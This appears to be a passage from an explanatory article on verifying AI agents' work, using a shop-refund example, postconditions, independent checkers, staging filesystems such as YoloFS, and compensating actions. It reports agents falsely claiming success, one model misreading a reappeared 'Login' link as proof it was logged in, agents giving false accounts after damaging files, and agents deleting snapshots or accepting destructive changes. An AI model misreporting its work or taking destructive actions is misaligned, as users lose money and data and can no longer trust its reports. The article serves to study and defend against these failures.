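No agent reported a failure. In 91 runs, the agent claimed success but, according to the check, hadn't done the task. Another five runs hit the step limit without reaching a conclusion, and 64 succeeded. Success depended heavily on the task. All 40 login runs succeeded, but 77 of 80 runs failed on two other tasks, counting elements and operating controls that changed on the page.

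In a separate test, the developer logged the agent out halfway through the task. One of the models reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs, which fits the evidence that agents usually report obvious errors. An older model logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as proof of success, and then clicked it, which logged it out. In its final message, it claimed to be logged in and cited the "Login" link that had reappeared as evidence.

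These figures come from one person's software and a few simple tasks, so they don't show how often agents fail in general. The developer also found five measurement errors in the checking software, including a test that could only report 100 per cent, so checks need testing too. The shopkeeper could remove one refund from a copy of the records and make sure the check flags the omission.

### Postconditions for the refund task

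A postcondition is a statement about the end state that must be true if the task was done. For full refunds on October orders that arrived more than seven days late, the shopkeeper could use these four:

| Postcondition | How to check it | A mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The number of refunds equals the number of eligible orders | Query the shop's database for October orders, match them with the courier's delivery dates, and count the refunds in the payment provider's records | The agent handled only the first 100 of 240 orders |
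| Each eligible order has exactly one refund | Match refunds to orders | The agent refunded order 1041 twice and skipped order 1077 |
| The amounts match | Compare each refund with the price paid, then compare the totals | The agent refunded $46.00 instead of $64.00 |
| No other order has a refund from this run | List the run's refunds and remove those for eligible orders | The agent refunded order 1058, which was only four days late |

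Comparing the number of refunds with the number of eligible orders is a good first check because it takes seconds. It isn't necessary, since the numbers must match if each eligible order has exactly one refund and no other order has any. The total amount refunded can be misleading on its own, because a $5 overpayment on one order and a $5 underpayment on another cancel out.

The check should use a different route from the action. Suppose the agent found the orders with `list_orders`, which returned 100 of 240 without a warning. A check that also used `list_orders` would get the same 100 and miss the other 140. If the agent was logged in to a test shop, a check with the same login would find all the refunds there, even though no customer had received any money.

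The agent also shouldn't write its own check. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when an AI writes both a program and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they reflect the original intention. *StateAct* (2026) describes a more independent arrangement, in which a separate checker sees only the user's instruction and the state of the machine, not the agent's messages, and can't edit anything. The checker also rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. A similar rule would have prevented the calendar events from counting as proof of the flight booking.

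A check can also run too early, for example before a new refund appears in the records. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) therefore uses a checker that returns "true", "false" or "unknown". After an ambiguous result such as a timeout, the wrapper waits and checks the postcondition. It repeats the action only if the checker returns "false", and it adds an idempotency key in case the check was wrong.

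They tested this in a simulator with 25 runs per condition. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the success rate rose from 64 to 100 per cent, and the share of runs with a duplicated action fell from 72 to 20 per cent. Runs with a duplicated action still counted as successes, probably because the formal postcondition covered the account's status and activation time but not the number of messages. The refund check likewise needs to specify "exactly one refund", because "a refund exists" would also be true after two payments.

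In a smaller comparison, about 80 per cent of runs succeeded with a check and no retry, 72 per cent with a check followed by a retry, and 58 per cent with a blind retry. There were too few runs to rank the first two, but most of the benefit seems to come from the check. Checking may help some models more than others. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking postconditions reduced incorrect final claims overall but made no difference for a GPT model that was already cautious about claiming success.

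### When the request was misunderstood

All four postconditions can pass even when the agent has done the wrong task. If the shopkeeper wanted to refund only the shipping charge but the check expects the full price, full refunds will pass. If the shopkeeper forgot to exclude wholesale customers in both the request and the check, refunds to them will pass too. Reading the data through a different route won't catch either mistake, because the check is based on the wrong definition of a correct refund.

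Some mistakes come from cases that nobody considered. Suppose a parcel sent in October never arrived. It has no delivery date, so both the agent and the check will miss it if they search for orders that arrived late, even though the customer who ordered it has the strongest claim to a refund.

The shopkeeper can reduce this risk by writing the postconditions before seeing the agent's plan, then checking a few cases near the boundary, such as orders placed on 30 September, seven or eight days late, or with missing dates. Reading the agent's summary also helps, because it can be good evidence of how the agent interpreted "refund", even though it is weak evidence that the money went out.

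### Dry runs, staged changes and snapshots

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. A dry run can miss problems if the preview leaves out important details or the data changes before the real run. A preview of the 48,000 deletions could have looked safe if it didn't show where the links led.

With staging, the agent makes its changes in a separate layer, and the real data stays the same until somebody commits them. A snapshot saves a state that the system can return to later. Restoring a snapshot of a whole database could erase orders that customers placed after the snapshot. A snapshot also offers little protection if the agent can delete it, as the PocketOS incident showed.

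*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent of cases, apologised in 21 per cent and gave a false account in 11 per cent. Where the report showed whether the damage could be reversed, it was permanent in 40 per cent of cases, took substantial effort to reverse in 29 per cent and was easy to reverse in 31 per cent. People are more likely to report serious losses, so the 40 per cent figure probably overstates how often damage is permanent.

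The researchers then built YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux that combines staging with snapshots:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS stages the changes, but the agent sees the files as if the changes were real.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
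4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

YoloFS can also ask the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, since no snapshot can undo the disclosure of a password.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the harmful changes as part of the job, such as a deployment script's deletion of the source folder.

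The original files were safe in all 11 tasks because the changes were still waiting for the user. But the researchers didn't test whether users would notice the three remaining problems, and the user studies suggest that some wouldn't. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out more than it would among hundreds of changes. Because there were only 11 tasks, the true rate of self-correction on similar tasks could be from about 39 to 94 per cent.

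On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 per cent of the time with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it. YoloFS also reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex, with its own sandbox, also averaged 0.4 prompts and completed every task.

Many programmers already use Git to undo mistakes, but Git covers only the files it tracks. Its history is also usually stored in a folder the agent can damage, as happened in the case of the 48,000 files. YoloFS covers every file the agent can reach and keeps the agent away from the originals.

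A disadvantage of staging is that other programs can't use the changes until the user commits them. The NaSh shell design by Gyawali and colleagues instead applies each change immediately and saves the old version in an "inverse overlay". The user gets a summary of all the changed files and can later reverse one command, or restore a single file, without undoing everything done since.

Suppose an agent corrects a price list on Monday and the shopkeeper finds a mistake in it on Thursday. With staging, the website would have kept the old prices until the shopkeeper approved the new ones. With an inverse overlay, the website would have used the new prices at once, and the shopkeeper could still restore the old list. But restoring it wouldn't change the invoices customers had already received. NaSh could warn the user if a later command had changed the same file, but finding other files that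 depended on the mistake is much harder. Gyawali and colleagues present a design without test results, so its practical value is less certain than YoloFS's.

### Compensating actions and what can't be undone

Neither system can take back a payment or an email. The alternative is a compensating action, which reduces the harm of an earlier action without restoring the original state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after a wrong email and cancelling a ticket for a fee.

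| Action | What the shopkeeper can do later | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a note on a customer's record | Restore the old text | Nothing, unless somebody relied on the new text |
| Cancel an order | Create it again | The goods may have sold out |
| Pay a refund to the wrong customer | Ask for the money back | The customer may refuse or have spent it |
| Send an email | Send a correction | The customer has read the first message |
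| Disclose a password | Change it | Somebody may already have used it |
| Delete the only copy of a file | Try to recover it | The loss may be permanent |

*POLAR* (2026) reviews agent systems and describes the saga pattern, which databases have used since the 1980s. Each step has a compensating action that reverses or offsets it. If a later step fails, the system carries out the compensating actions in reverse order. For example, if an agent issued store credit and closed a complaint before a later step failed, it would reopen the complaint and then cancel the credit.

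Gyawali and colleagues propose that services provide an undo operation for each API call and state the conditions for using it. If the shop can cancel store credit within 24 hours but a courier collection only within one hour, it can undo the whole job only during the first hour. Service developers would have to build these operations. Few agent systems support undo so far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back.

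An undo button that reverses only part of a job can give users false confidence. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a dialog that previews what an undo would restore and marks the steps it can't reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit authorisation for any action that has no compensating action.

The order of steps also matters. If the agent pays the refunds and waits for the postconditions to pass before emailing the customers, a missing refund will delay an email instead of making it false.

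A repair can introduce its own errors, so it needs checking too. The reviewers in *SecondChance* (2026) asked whether the wrong values were back to normal, whether the agent had disclosed the error before correcting it, whether the user had agreed to the correction, and whether the agent had made any other change without consent. They also checked the agent's statements against the tool results. If an agent reverses a wrong refund without telling the customer, the balance may be correct, but the customer will see two unexplained transactions.

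### When delegation saves time

A simple model shows how checking and undo affect whether delegation is worthwhile. Let T be the time a person needs to do the task, I the time to instruct the agent and C the time to check its work. Let f be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the check catches, R the time to repair a caught failure and L the cost of an uncaught one. The average saving is

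T − I − C − f × d × R − f × (1 − d) × L.

Suppose the task takes 60 minutes by hand, 5 to explain and 10 to check. The agent fails 20 per cent of the time, and the check catches 70 per cent of the failures, which take 40 minutes each to repair. Before counting uncaught errors, delegation takes

5 + 10 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 40 = 20.6 minutes

and saves 39.4. Uncaught errors occur in 6 per cent of runs, or about one in 17. Delegation therefore stops saving time if each one costs more than 39.4 ÷ 0.06, or about 657 minutes. That is roughly 11 hours of work, or the equivalent in money.

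| Situation | Minutes saved before uncaught errors | Break-even cost of an uncaught error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 39.4 | 657 |
| The check catches 54% of failures, as in the third user study | 40.7 | 444 |
| The check catches 90% | 37.8 | 1,890 |
| The check catches 90% but takes 20 minutes | 27.8 | 1,390 |
| Only 10% of runs fail | 42.2 | 1,407 |

A worse check appears to save more time at first because the user repairs fewer mistakes, but the missed mistakes cause trouble later. If skipping the check meant catching nothing, the 10-minute check in the original example would save time overall whenever an uncaught mistake took up more than about 111 minutes of the user's time.

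The model assumes that the person would do the task perfectly by hand, that every repair works and that the check raises no false alarms. It also uses averages, which can hide a small chance of a ruinous loss. Being able to undo mistakes helps mainly by reducing L. If the shopkeeper needed only an hour to undo any error found late, delegation would still save about 36 minutes per task. If an uncaught error destroyed records that took two 40-hour weeks to rebuild, delegation would lose an average of more than four hours per task.
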